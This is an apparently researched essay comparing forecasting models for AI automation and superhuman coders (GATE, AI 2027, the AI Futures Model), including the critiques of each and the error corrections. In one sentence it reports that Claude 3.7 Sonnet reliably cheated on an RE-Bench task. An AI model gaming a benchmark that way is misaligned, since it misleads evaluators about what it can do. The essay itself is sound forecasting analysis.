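Neither Epoch AI's documentation nor its launch post gives a date for full automation. The launch post says only that the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions. The AI Futures Project's 2034 date presumably comes from running the online version of GATE.

Stepping through the paper's equations one year at a time gives a rough test of the date. The figures below come from such a calculation, not from GATE itself, so the investment plan is a guess. In it, chips get a fifth of world output from 2025, and half of all compute goes to training. Software research gets $500 billion a year, a hundred times Epoch's starting figure, and hardware research gets $1 trillion a year, ten times its starting figure. Output growth rises from 5% in 2025 to 23% in 2027 and 30% from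 2029.

| Change to the calculation | Training run reaches the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2034 |
| World output grows only 3% a year | Early 2036 |
| Research budgets stay at their starting level | Late 2036 |
| Chip spending starts at $220 billion and grows 3% a year | Mid-2040s |
| Software research responds to money with an exponent of 0.4 | Late 2032 |
| Compute requirement of 10^33 | Early 2028 |

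The date in the first row agrees with the AI Futures Project's, partly by luck, since a different split between training and running AI would have moved it by some months. Epoch AI's documentation gives returns to research of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, but the exponents in the paper's appendix, which are used here, imply about 0.44 and 1.8. With the documentation's software value, the first date would be about a year earlier.

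Switching off most of the loop from output to investment (second row) delays the date by little more than a year, because the planner has already built most of the chips that fast expansion allows by the time automation has made the world much richer. Starting from $220 billion of chip spending, close to Epoch's estimate of actual spending in 2024, delays the date by about a decade. So the early date depends much more on the planner's willingness to spend trillions in advance than on AI's later contribution to output.

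Keeping research budgets at their starting level delays the dates by about two years. A hundredfold increase in software spending, sustained for ten years, makes software about 74 times as efficient as at the start, while unchanged spending makes it 24 times as efficient. The difference is half an order of magnitude, out of the six that the planner needs.

Setting the exponent to 0.4 comes closest to adding AI researchers, because it removes Epoch's adjustment for the rising price of research. Software then becomes about 620 times as efficient in ten years, and the date becomes about two years earlier. The higher exponent applies from 2025, before AI could replace many researchers, and never rises further, so this isn't a proper test of automated research. In a fuller version, the effect would start later and might end up larger. The dates in the rows that delay automation are probably too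 early, except in the row with 3% growth, because the others keep the first row's fast output growth.

### The runs Epoch has published

Epoch AI names the compute requirement, the FLOP gap and the returns to hardware and software research as the settings that matter most, and it promised a sensitivity analysis of each. A higher compute requirement delays full automation, and higher returns to research bring it forward. A wider FLOP gap should also bring it forward, because AI starts adding to output sooner, but this works only through the investment loop, which had little effect in the calculation above.

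The closest published comparison is in Potlogea and Ho's post. They ran GATE with its default settings and again with three optional sources of slowdown added, and reported economic growth rather than dates.

Three assumptions can slow automation in the model. The first, the "R&D wedge", is set to 10 and makes the planner underrate the benefits of research, as a company might if competitors could copy its ideas. The second makes investors unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. The third prevents people from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

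In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. With all three brakes on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, but it still passes 30% around full automation. Each brake should delay full automation, but the post doesn't say by how long.

The wedge is the closest thing in GATE to a reduced research effort, and by itself it barely changed investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty lowered AI investment that year from 24% of world output to about 15%. The wedge may have so little effect because λ, the exponent on research spending, is small. If λ is 0.14, cutting research spending by a factor of ten slows research by only 28%.

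### What the reviewers objected to

Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* is a review by Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the GATE paper and skimmed parts of it. He thought GATE handled earning money from AI and building chip factories better than earlier models did, but he couldn't tell how it accounted for AI speeding up research as it became faster and more capable. As far as he could see, its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, which he considered a fatal flaw.

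He also tried the online version. Its 95th-percentile scenario, meant to be near the aggressive end of Epoch's range, was much less aggressive than his own median. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that no settings could make up the difference. The equations support him, because a user can raise λ but can't make research respond to the number or quality of AI researchers.

Greenblatt also noted that GATE doesn't set aside compute for research experiments, although he believed companies used more compute for research than for training or useful inference. This omission makes GATE's dates earlier, because reserving chips for experiments would leave the planner fewer for training and delay full automation.

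Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who was much more positive and recommended publication. His only real disagreement was with treating digital workers as labour that an economy accumulates, because he thought it accumulates algorithms, software and specialised equipment instead. He offered his other points as next steps. One addressed what he called a significant limitation, that GATE fixes how well AI and human work complement each other. AI that does routine tasks makes an experienced worker more valuable, but better AI might later supervise or replace that worker. He thought letting this relationship change could significantly alter how automation unfolds.

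Golub also wanted Epoch to study taxes, subsidies and other distortions to investment, which he said could have large effects on timelines. The long delay from a slower start on chip spending, shown in the table above, fits that view. He doubted that companies necessarily invest too little in AI research, since they also ignore the risks their AI creates for everyone else. He asked for a clearer account of how extra compute for running AI can replace training, which accounts for 2.5 of GATE's 10.8 orders of magnitude.

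*GATE* addresses some of Golub's concerns by including the research wedge and listing the planner and the fixed complementarity among its limitations. Its answer on research automation is weaker. It argues that measuring research by spending makes more sense as AI reduces the need for human researchers, and that users can adjust the exponent. Potlogea and Ho later acknowledged that some AI researchers consider GATE far too conservative because it leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by software. Other critics find the model too aggressive, and Potlogea and Ho took the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. They did not add the missing loop.

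### A date that Epoch doesn't forecast

Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are conditional on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It considers them much more reliable as a guide to how the parts of the economy interact than as numerical estimates. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* calls GATE a framework for exploring automation. The software can fail to find the planner's best plan, so Epoch advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists.

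The default run also predicts 23% economic growth in 2027, which GATE developers Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. It puts AI investment in 2025 at about $25 trillion, far more than companies had planned; for comparison, Potlogea and Ho cite the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. They can't fully explain the gap, but they suggest that the world may be investing too little, or that investors may know of something the model leaves out.

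Quoting 2034 as Epoch's forecast therefore means relying on a run whose first three years Epoch's own researchers don't believe. The date is also for automating every task in the economy, including physical work, which GATE assumes AI can do without waiting for robots. It is still useful as a conditional result, because it shows that under GATE's assumptions, an economy that invested on this scale could reach full automation in about ten years without AI doing any of the research.

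## What happens to the AI 2027 dates when the speedup is removed?

The timeline model Lifland trusted more when he published AI 2027 puts the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) around the start of 2029. Removing AI's growing help with research moves that date to March 2031. AI 2027's simpler model also depends on this speedup, and an error in the code made AI's help grow too early in both models.

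Lifland and Jurkovic's two models each estimate how many months of work remain before a superhuman coder (SC) at the 2024 pace of AI progress, then simulate how quickly the leading company gets through that work as AI speeds it up. The models differ in how they estimate the amount of work.

### Time-horizon extension

The simpler model extends METR's trend. One simulation goes through these steps:

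1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and draw the horizon an SC would need.
2. Count the doublings in between and multiply them by a doubling time, which may stay constant, shrink by 10% with each doubling, or grow by 10%.
3. Add time for making the AI fast and cheap enough.
4. Work through the total at a pace that rises as AI helps more.
5. Subtract about a month for the companies' more advanced internal models.

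With Lifland's median inputs and a constant doubling time, the doublings take 73 months, and speed and cost add 4 more, for a total of 77 months of work. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 41 months.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave the second model much more weight because it estimates the obstacles one by one, whereas the simpler model raises the required horizon to allow for them. The second model starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as making low-level code run faster or fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one that models could pass by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

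The median human expert scored 0.66 on these tasks after eight hours, and the best AI scored about 0.6. In the model, the benchmark is saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly the estimated average for the best human given eight hours. A curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026, but the simulation draws the date from each forecaster's estimate. Lifland's 80% interval for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

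An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still lack much of what an SC needs. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of work at the 2024 pace. The last column comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied its own estimates for the same model.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
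| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Most of these figures are judgments with very wide ranges. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for working without ready-made tests runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

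### How the speedup shortens the work

In both models, the AI R&D progress multiplier starts near 1 and rises as the company gets through the work. Its median value at SC is 5.5 for Jurkovic and 8.5 for Lifland, whose 80% interval runs from 2.5 to 40. The multiplier applies only to the software half of progress, while compute growth never accelerates. The overall pace, relative to 2024, is therefore

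pace = (multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

With a multiplier of 8.5, progress is 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

Lifland meant the multiplier minus one to grow by a constant percentage with each month of work, but the code made the multiplier itself grow that way. If the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the intended rule gives 1.87 halfway through the work (one plus the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5), while the code gives 3.06 (the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5).

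The next table follows both versions through 60 months of work.

| Work completed | Multiplier, as intended | Months passed | Multiplier, in the code | Months passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 14 | 1.83 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 26 | 3.06 | 21 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 34 | 5.10 | 27 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 39 | 8.50 | 31 |

Without any speedup, the same work takes 60 months. The intended version saves 21 months and the published code saves 29, though the multiplier starts and ends at the same values in both. The published code saves more because an error makes AI's help substantial much too soon.

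The wait isn't very sensitive to the multiplier's final value, because the multiplier gets close to that value only when little work remains. With the intended version, replacing Lifland's 8.5 with Jurkovic's 5.5 adds about three months. The ends of Lifland's interval, 2.5 and 40, give waits of 49 and 30 months, so a sixteenfold difference in how much an SC speeds up research changes the wait by about a year and a half.

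The authors disclosed the error in December 2025. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing it would have moved the time-horizon model's median about nine months later. As expected, this is close to the eight-month difference in the worked example, which uses 60 months of work, roughly the model's median.

### The removal test

The March 2031 figure comes from an online discussion soon after AI 2027 came out. One participant guessed that AI's help along the way made an SC arrive about 1.5 times as fast, then ran the published code for the benchmarks-and-gaps model without that help. Lifland's median time to an SC, counted from April 2025, rose from about 45 months to 71, so the speedup had made the SC arrive about 1.6 times as fast.

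*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, reports a much larger effect. Titotal also compared Lifland's simulations of this model with and without the speedup, and found that the median date was four years later without it. The most likely year barely changed, which could mislead someone who only glanced at the graph.

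Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that hiring would slow from about 2028 and compute growth from 2029. This slowdown could explain the difference, though neither account gives its exact settings. Suppose an AI saturates RE-Bench in early 2027 and the company then has Lifland's 42.5 months of work left. Without the speedup, it finishes in mid-2030 if there is no slowdown and in mid-2032 if there is. That gap is about the same as the gap between the results of the two removal tests. If this explanation is right, the speedup brings the model's dates forward partly by getting the work done before hiring and compute growth slow.

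Both tests are also closer to freezing the speedup than to removing it, because the 2024 pace already included some help from AI. That help was too small to make much difference here.

Lifland published the comparison for the time-horizon model only as charts, without stating the medians. He described AI's help as important in both models. The rough dates in the table are based on his median inputs and leave out the slowdown in compute and hiring.

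| Speedup | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | August 2031 | July 2028 |
| As intended | May 2029 | May 2027 |
| As in the code | July 2028 | December 2026 |

With a constant doubling time, the speedup in the code saves just over three years, and the intended speedup saves a little over two. If the doubling time shrinks, the savings fall to 19 and 14 months respectively, because there is less work for AI to speed up.

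If compute and hiring slowed as assumed, the August 2031 date would move to late 2034, but the July 2028 date would move by only about three months. When the assumed trend is slower, reaching a superhuman coder (SC) in the model before the other inputs weaken depends more on AI speeding up the research.

### The date in the scenario

The AI 2027 scenario has a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, earlier than any of Lifland's medians. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained the group's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the group made few changes in response to the models. Removing the speedup from the models therefore doesn't directly give a new date for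 the scenario.

With Lifland's median multipliers, a company that reached an SC in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would have completed 44 months of work under the published formula and 35 under the intended one. Without a speedup, the same work would take until late 2028 under the published formula and March 2028 under the intended one. The intended formula also fits the scenario better. The scenario has AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. The intended formula reaches that multiplier in about March 2026, while the published one reaches it in autumn 2025.

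### The May 2025 revision

A month after publication, Lifland revised both models in response to suggestions from Peter Johnson, who also raised the double-counting problem. The time-horizon model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median from December 2028 to March 2030.

The largest change was to how the model converts AI's help into progress. In the April version, the simulated company received the full multiplier at every stage, however much research it had already done. The May version calculates how much AI adds to research labour and combines that labour with compute to get research effort. As in Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative effort produces the same amount of progress, so the gain from AI's help partly fades.

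The table shows Lifland's estimate of how many months each change added to the median.

| Change | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Shrinking doublings more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New assumptions about labour growth | 0 | +4 |
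| New assumptions about compute growth | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shrink | +1 | +1 |
| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

The rows don't add up exactly, because Lifland estimated each effect from 5,000 random simulations and expected errors of a month or two. Raising software's share brings the date forward because AI speeds up only the software part of progress. The new assumptions about labour and compute delay only the second model's date, probably because more of its simulations are still running when the changes take effect.

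The May version still contained the interpolation error. Fixing that too moved the time-horizon median to November 2029, 27 months later than in the original. Diminishing returns account for about 13 of those months and the interpolation error for about nine, so most of the delay came from making the speedup smaller or later. The model still assumed that AI speeds up research, with the same multiplier at SC. Together, the corrections lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

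These corrections amount to testing a reduced speedup, and they move the date about as far as removing the speedup does in the other model. A modeller who accepts that AI will greatly speed up research can therefore still forecast a date about two years too early by getting the timing and the diminishing returns wrong.

### Titotal's objections to the speedup

Titotal found the interpolation problem before the authors knew they had made a mistake. Titotal ran the published formula backwards and got a speedup factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI's help had since made AI progress about two thirds faster. Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster over those years. The published formula would need a multiplier of only about 1.17 at SC to give a factor of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025. Titotal concluded that the equation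 was unjustified and that the authors had given little reason for choosing it.

Lifland first replied in June 2025 that he had not looked closely at this part of the critique, but that the size of the speedup seemed reasonable to him. By December he had found that the code didn't implement the formula he intended. He had chosen that formula because he thought doubling the percentage speedup was about equally hard at any level, whether from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%.

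To test the formula, the group collected six people's estimates of the multiplier for past AI systems before looking at what the formula implied. The estimates averaged 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-2 set at 1. According to the group's response, a curve through 1.09 that reached 8.5 after another 60 months of work matched the earlier estimates fairly well.

This answers titotal's objection about the past, but it gives almost no evidence about whether 8.5 is the right value at SC. With 8.5, the intended formula gives a multiplier of 1.02 at two years' worth of work before the start of the simulation. With 2.5 it would give 1.03, and with 40 it would give 1.01. Nobody can estimate past multipliers precisely enough to tell these apart. The value at SC therefore rests on the authors' judgment of how useful such an AI would be, and titotal is right that they had little data to support it.

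Titotal also objected to the label "exponential" for simulations with a constant doubling time, because time horizons in those simulations grow faster than exponentially in calendar time once AI speeds up research. The AI 2027 authors agreed that the label was confusing and added that it describes the trend before AI's help. Choosing the "exponential" setting therefore does not remove the speedup.

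A broader complaint was that the model has too many parameters for the 11 data points on METR's trend. The authors replied that they would otherwise have to use intuition to allow for effects such as AI's help, and that putting numbers on them was more transparent. Although publishing the numbers doesn't make them better founded, the removal test supports the authors on transparency, since a critic can switch off a multiplier in published code but not an intuitive adjustment.

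### The same model with larger gaps

FutureSearch's forecasters used the benchmarks-and-gaps model with their own estimates and got a median of January 2032, three years later than Lifland's. They roughly agreed with him about when AI would saturate RE-Bench but disagreed about how much work would be left after that.

Dan Schwarz explains FutureSearch's reasons in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025). FutureSearch and Lifland disagreed most about AI working without ready-made feedback. Developers train AI on tasks where they can check the results, for example by running tests on its code. Schwarz finds it hard to imagine that developing an AI to do a task that takes a person six months could itself take much less than six months, because people may need that long to produce examples or check the AI's work. Lifland had expected skill at long, checkable projects to carry over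 to vaguer ones, though he acknowledged that progress on checkable tasks had repeatedly affected the real world less than he expected.

FutureSearch also doubted that results from small code changes could be extrapolated to 20,000-line changes in a codebase of 500,000 lines. It expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the other forecasters relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. It thought the most likely source of unforeseen difficulties was communication, since a team of AI agents would have to agree on an approach, divide up the work and combine the results. Lifland later found a mistake in his own reasoning about speed and cost. The corrected reasoning would have given about 8 months from one set of data and 22 from another, compared with his published median of 6.9.

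FutureSearch's median gaps add up to 32 months more work than Lifland's, and its date is 37 months later. AI's help should make the difference in dates smaller than the difference in work, but the assumed slowdown after 2028 could offset that help. FutureSearch may also have assumed a smaller speedup, since the published table of multipliers at SC covers only Lifland and Jurkovic. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps, but they are clearly large enough to matter about as much as the speedup, whose removal delayed Lifland's date by about 26 months in the March 2031 test.

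FutureSearch's overall forecast was even later, November 2033, because Schwarz and his colleagues also allowed for government intervention, geopolitical crises, and the possibility that companies would have setbacks or prioritize other goals over building a superhuman coder.

The speedup also saves more time when the gaps are larger. With the intended formula and Lifland's median multipliers, AI's help shortens his 42.5 months of work by about 15 months and FutureSearch's 74.6 months by about 26.

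## Does the assumed shape of the capability trend matter more than the speedup?

AI 2027's time-horizon model and the AI Futures Model both include superexponential growth in time horizons as well as the research speedup. This growth would accelerate progress even if AI gave researchers no help.

### How infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months

In AI 2027's superexponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for *n* doublings is

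months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

The total time for *n* doublings stays below 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however large *n* gets. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029. Most of the growth comes late, because the horizon grows about 96-fold each time half of the remaining time passes. A horizon of 15 minutes reaches 24 hours after 22 months and more than a working year after another 11.

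The next table shows the months needed to get from a starting horizon to a required one, with no help from AI.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | One month | 42 | 28 |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 1,200 years | 104 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 234 | 45 |

Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs runs from one month to 1,200 years. AI would reach the upper end more than five years after the lower end if every doubling of the horizon took the same time, but only 13 months after it if each doubling were faster than the last. The starting horizon matters even less under that second assumption. An AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach a ten-year horizon eight months later than one that started at 15 minutes.

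The 10% figure matters much more. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%. Yet the April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. Titotal objected that the number was given without a reason or a range. Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and added a range in the May revision.

Peter Johnson reran the model with absurd starting horizons and found that the forecast was insensitive to them. Lifland's 80% interval for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, so horizons in the superexponential runs typically became infinite after 25 to 90 months, whatever their starting value. These runs made up 45% of the total and tended to finish first, so they largely determined the median. Johnson thought that an assumption with this much influence should appear at the front of the forecast rather than in a table of inputs.

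Lifland accepted that he should have made it more prominent. He pointed out that the medians in Johnson's test still ranged from 2027 to 2035, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when horizons started very short. He said the argument for superexponential growth is weaker at short horizons, so the model should have given it a lower probability there. In the May revision, doubling times shrink from the start in only 25% of runs, and in most of the others they begin to shrink later, as horizons get longer.

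### What happens without either source of acceleration

In single runs, the time-horizon model gives a date of January 2027 if doubling times shrink and September 2028 if they don't. This 20-month gap understates the effect of the trend's shape because both runs include the research speedup.

In the appendix he added to *Timelines Forecast* in May 2025, Lifland also charts the revised models without shrinking doubling times, and then without either those or the AI research speedup, but again doesn't state the medians. The dates below are estimates based on his median inputs to the April time-horizon model, using the speedup he intended instead of the faulty version in the code. The last column adds the slowdown in hiring and compute growth that *Timelines Forecast* assumes in its other model.

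| Sources of acceleration | SC date, no slowdown | SC date, with slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | August 2031 | Late 2034 |
| Research speedup only | May 2029 | Around the end of 2029 |
| Shrinking doublings only | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| Both | May 2027 | May 2027 |

Without the slowdown, shrinking doublings alone shorten the timeline by 37 months and the speedup alone shortens it by 27. Together they shorten it by 51 months, 13 fewer than the sum. With both included, removing the shrinking doublings adds 24 months and removing the speedup instead adds 14, which sum to 38, less than the combined effect of 51.

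The two contributions don't sum to the total because each effect changes how much time the other can save. If the doublings stop shrinking, more work remains, so AI's help saves more time. Likewise, shrinking doublings save more time if AI doesn't help. In this model, the two effects multiply. Shrinking doublings cut the wait by about 49% and AI's help cuts it by about 36%, regardless of whether the other effect is present. These percentages compare the two assumptions more fairly than months do, because they don't depend on which assumption the modeller removes first.

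With the faulty speedup in the published code, AI's help also cuts the wait by about 49%, so the two assumptions mattered equally in the version that AI 2027 used. The shape of the trend mattered more only after the correction.

The slowdown makes the overlap much larger. Either source alone brings the SC forward by five or six years, because it gets most of the work done before hiring and compute growth weaken. Adding the other saves only another one and a half to two and a half years. Removing both puts the model's date in the mid-2030s, but a critic who removes only one may conclude that it hardly matters.

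In June 2025, Lifland said the revised models gave a roughly 25–40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. He said the chance would be much lower, but still above 10%, for someone confident that doublings don't get easier by themselves.

### From 2028 to 2049 with one parameter

The AI Futures Model measures the difficulty of doubling the time horizon by how much effective compute must increase. With its exponential setting, every doubling requires the same proportional increase, so horizons grow exponentially over time only while effective compute does.

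With Kokotajlo's inputs in December 2025, the model gave an automated coder (AC) in 2029. When he switched to exponential growth and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. When he also replaced the longer-run doubling time with the recent one of about four months, the model gave 2030. A fast exponential trend can therefore bring the date nearly as early as a superexponential one, provided the recent pace lasts.

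Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other inputs fixed. He thought someone who rejects superexponential growth has to mean something different by "time horizon", and so might require a different horizon for an AC.

Thomas Kwa of METR found that this one parameter could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date assumes exponential growth, which gives 2034 with Kokotajlo's inputs. One likely reason for the 15-year difference is the required horizon. Lifland's median for an AC was about 125 years of work, which Kokotajlo considered far too long, so he set his own lower. This disagreement has little effect on the date if each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, but it has more effect under exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same amount.

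The extra doublings also fall in a period of slower compute growth, which the AI Futures Model assumes will begin after 2030. Kwa approximates this assumption with growth of 2x a year in 2030, declining to 1.25x by 2058. At 1.25x a year, compute takes more than three years to double.

A very slightly superexponential trend doesn't bring the AC date forward much. One user of the online model got an AC in 2042 with constant doublings, and another got January 2040 when each doubling was 1% easier than the last. Over 20 doublings, a 1% reduction each time lowers their total difficulty by 9%, while a 10% reduction lowers it by 56%. To choose between these values, a forecaster would have to know how the difficulty of year-long tasks compares with that of day-long ones.

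Kwa doubts that anyone can determine the shape of the capability trend, because the time horizon is too poorly defined for very long tasks. For example, it isn't clear how much feedback a manager should give an AI during a three-year project. Kwa thinks estimates of how much AI helps researchers could give a narrower range of dates.

He showed Lifland how with a calculation. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% (an uplift of 1.6x) a year later. If automation keeps following the same S-shaped curve, AI reaches 95% by the time its horizon is 14 years, well short of 125 years. That should put the date before about 2045 even with exponential growth. Lifland corrected the 1.6x to 1.8x, which would make the curve steeper and the date earlier, but he doubted that such uncertain figures could narrow the range much. They agreed that uplift might be the better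 measure by the end of 2026. Even then, the calculation assumes that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the early part of the curve suggests, so some uncertainty about the trend's shape would remain.

### Should horizons grow superexponentially?

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on the argument that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

Titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Taken literally, an infinite horizon means succeeding at tasks that would take a person forever. Another critic noted that even a superintelligence is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 100 years to 10,000 but would always be finite.

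This dispute depends on the definition of a horizon. For Kokotajlo, it is the task length beyond which hiring a human would be the better choice. If AI is better at every length, there is no such crossover point, so the horizon can be infinite without requiring an infinitely long task. But METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether a human would do better. Lifland and Jurkovic concede in a footnote that on this definition the horizon may never become infinite, because success rates could keep falling as tasks get longer. The success rates of METR's human testers also fall with task length. The argument for an infinite horizon is strong under Kokotajlo's definition, but the models extrapolate the horizon METR measures.

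Even on Kokotajlo's definition, the argument is little help in predicting the next few years. Horizons could grow exponentially for a decade and then jump when someone invents a new method. Kokotajlo accepts this possibility, but replies that a forecaster who doesn't know when the jump will come should still assign a rising probability that it has happened, which has an effect similar to a smooth curve. That supports some acceleration on average, but it doesn't justify assuming 10% per doubling starting in 2025.

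The other conceptual argument is about skills. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one-day to two-day projects, because one-month and two-month projects need mostly the same planning and error-correction. Under AI 2027's rule, the later step takes about 63% as long as the earlier one. Titotal doubted this even for people, since an amateur with tutorials can often do a week's job, while a year's job takes long experience. Tutorials and worked examples are also scarcer for long projects, which should matter more for AI systems because they learn from huge amounts of data. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves warn that the human pattern may not apply to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

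Titotal also objected to the delayed start of superexponential growth in the May revision. He argued that if the recent steepening of METR's trend was evidence for such growth, it made little sense for most simulations to begin without it. Lifland answered that the conceptual case for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons. Going from 100 to 1,000 years seems far easier to him than going from one day to ten days, but he is less sure that going from one week to ten weeks is easier. This reasoning fits the revision better than the original model.

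One of the original arguments was that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. Titotal showed that it would make the trend look less so. If early models sat unreleased for months and recent ones didn't, progress measured between release dates looks faster than it was. Lifland withdrew the argument.

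Past data can't determine which curve is right. Titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Newer data haven't settled which shape is right. Thirteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AI 2027's median doubling time gives an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours if the doubling time stays constant and 2.4 hours if it shrinks, leaving out any speedup from AI. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, longer than either, but a constant doubling time of about three and a half months would explain it just as well as a shrinking one. The two curves separate clearly only after about two years, when the constant doubling time gives 10 hours and the shrinking one gives 38. Both are beyond what METR can measure reliably, since an 80% horizon of 10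 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 50 hours. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, just when the measurements could show whether horizons were heading for infinity.

### Which assumption matters more in which model

In AI 2027's benchmarks-and-gaps model, the speedup matters far more than the shape of the trend. The model extrapolates time horizons only from RE-Bench saturation to month-long tasks, which is about five doublings at Lifland's medians. These take 15 months if every doubling takes three months, and 12 if successive doublings get faster, out of 42.5 months of work in all. Removing the speedup delayed the model's median by 26 months.

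However, the three-month doubling time already includes some superexponential growth. The forecasters shortened it from 4.5 months partly because doublings might get easier before saturation, and titotal noticed that they used the shorter figure even in runs labelled exponential. Using 4.5 months instead would add seven or eight months of work, which is still much less than the effect of the speedup.

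The assumed shape matters more than the speedup in the AI Futures Model. Switching to exponential growth moves Kokotajlo's AC date from 2029 to 2034, which more than doubles the wait from the end of 2025. The speedup would matter as much only if AI made overall progress more than twice as fast, on average, over the whole period before an AC. That seems unlikely, because AI's help starts small, mostly affects coding, and is limited by the compute available for experiments. The shape matters less if the recent four-month doubling time continues, since switching to exponential growth then delays Kokotajlo's date by only about a year.

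Davidson's model and GATE don't use time horizons, so their dates don't depend on this assumption. METR's simpler model also leaves out superexponential growth, but it still projects that AI will automate 99% of AI research in about 2032.

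## Why did the AI Futures Model give later dates than AI 2027?

The AI Futures Model predicts a superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031 when every input is set to Lifland's median. AI 2027's time-horizon model predicted January 2027 when its inputs were set the same way. Slower growth in compute and staff explains part of the difference, but the largest change was to the research feedback loop. AI still speeds up research in the new model, but by much less in the years before an SC.

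### How the loop works

Each turn of the loop has six steps:

1. Effective compute sets the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve, and AI keeps getting more efficient at each task after it first becomes able to do it.
2. The company divides its human coders and its AI coders among the tasks in the most productive way. The tasks are strong complements (a CES function with ρ = −2), so the ones AI does badly hold back the total.
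3. Extra coders working in parallel bring diminishing returns. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, so 100 times the labour gets experiments coded about 10 times as fast.
4. Coding speed and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through. They are mild complements, with a ρ of about −0.15.
5. Research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, multiplies the value of those experiments. The result is research effort.
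6. Research effort improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop returns to the first step.

The time horizon trend affects only the first step, where it sets how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs. The small double-counting error that the group later fixed came from the human-only history used to convert the trend into effective compute.

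The company in the model splits its chips between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. A real company might move chips to experiments once AI coding takes little compute, but the modeled company can't. The model also leaves out automated hardware research and the extra investment that a richer economy could afford, so its feedback loop includes fewer effects than Davidson's.

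### What an automated coder adds

In the group's median case, coding uplift reaches 32x when an AC arrives. The third step reduces this to a factor of about 5.7. The fourth step reduces it again, by an amount that depends on how much unlimited coding labour alone could speed up research. The group's 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2x to about 200x. The table applies the model's formulas to both ends of that interval and to 20x, their geometric mean.

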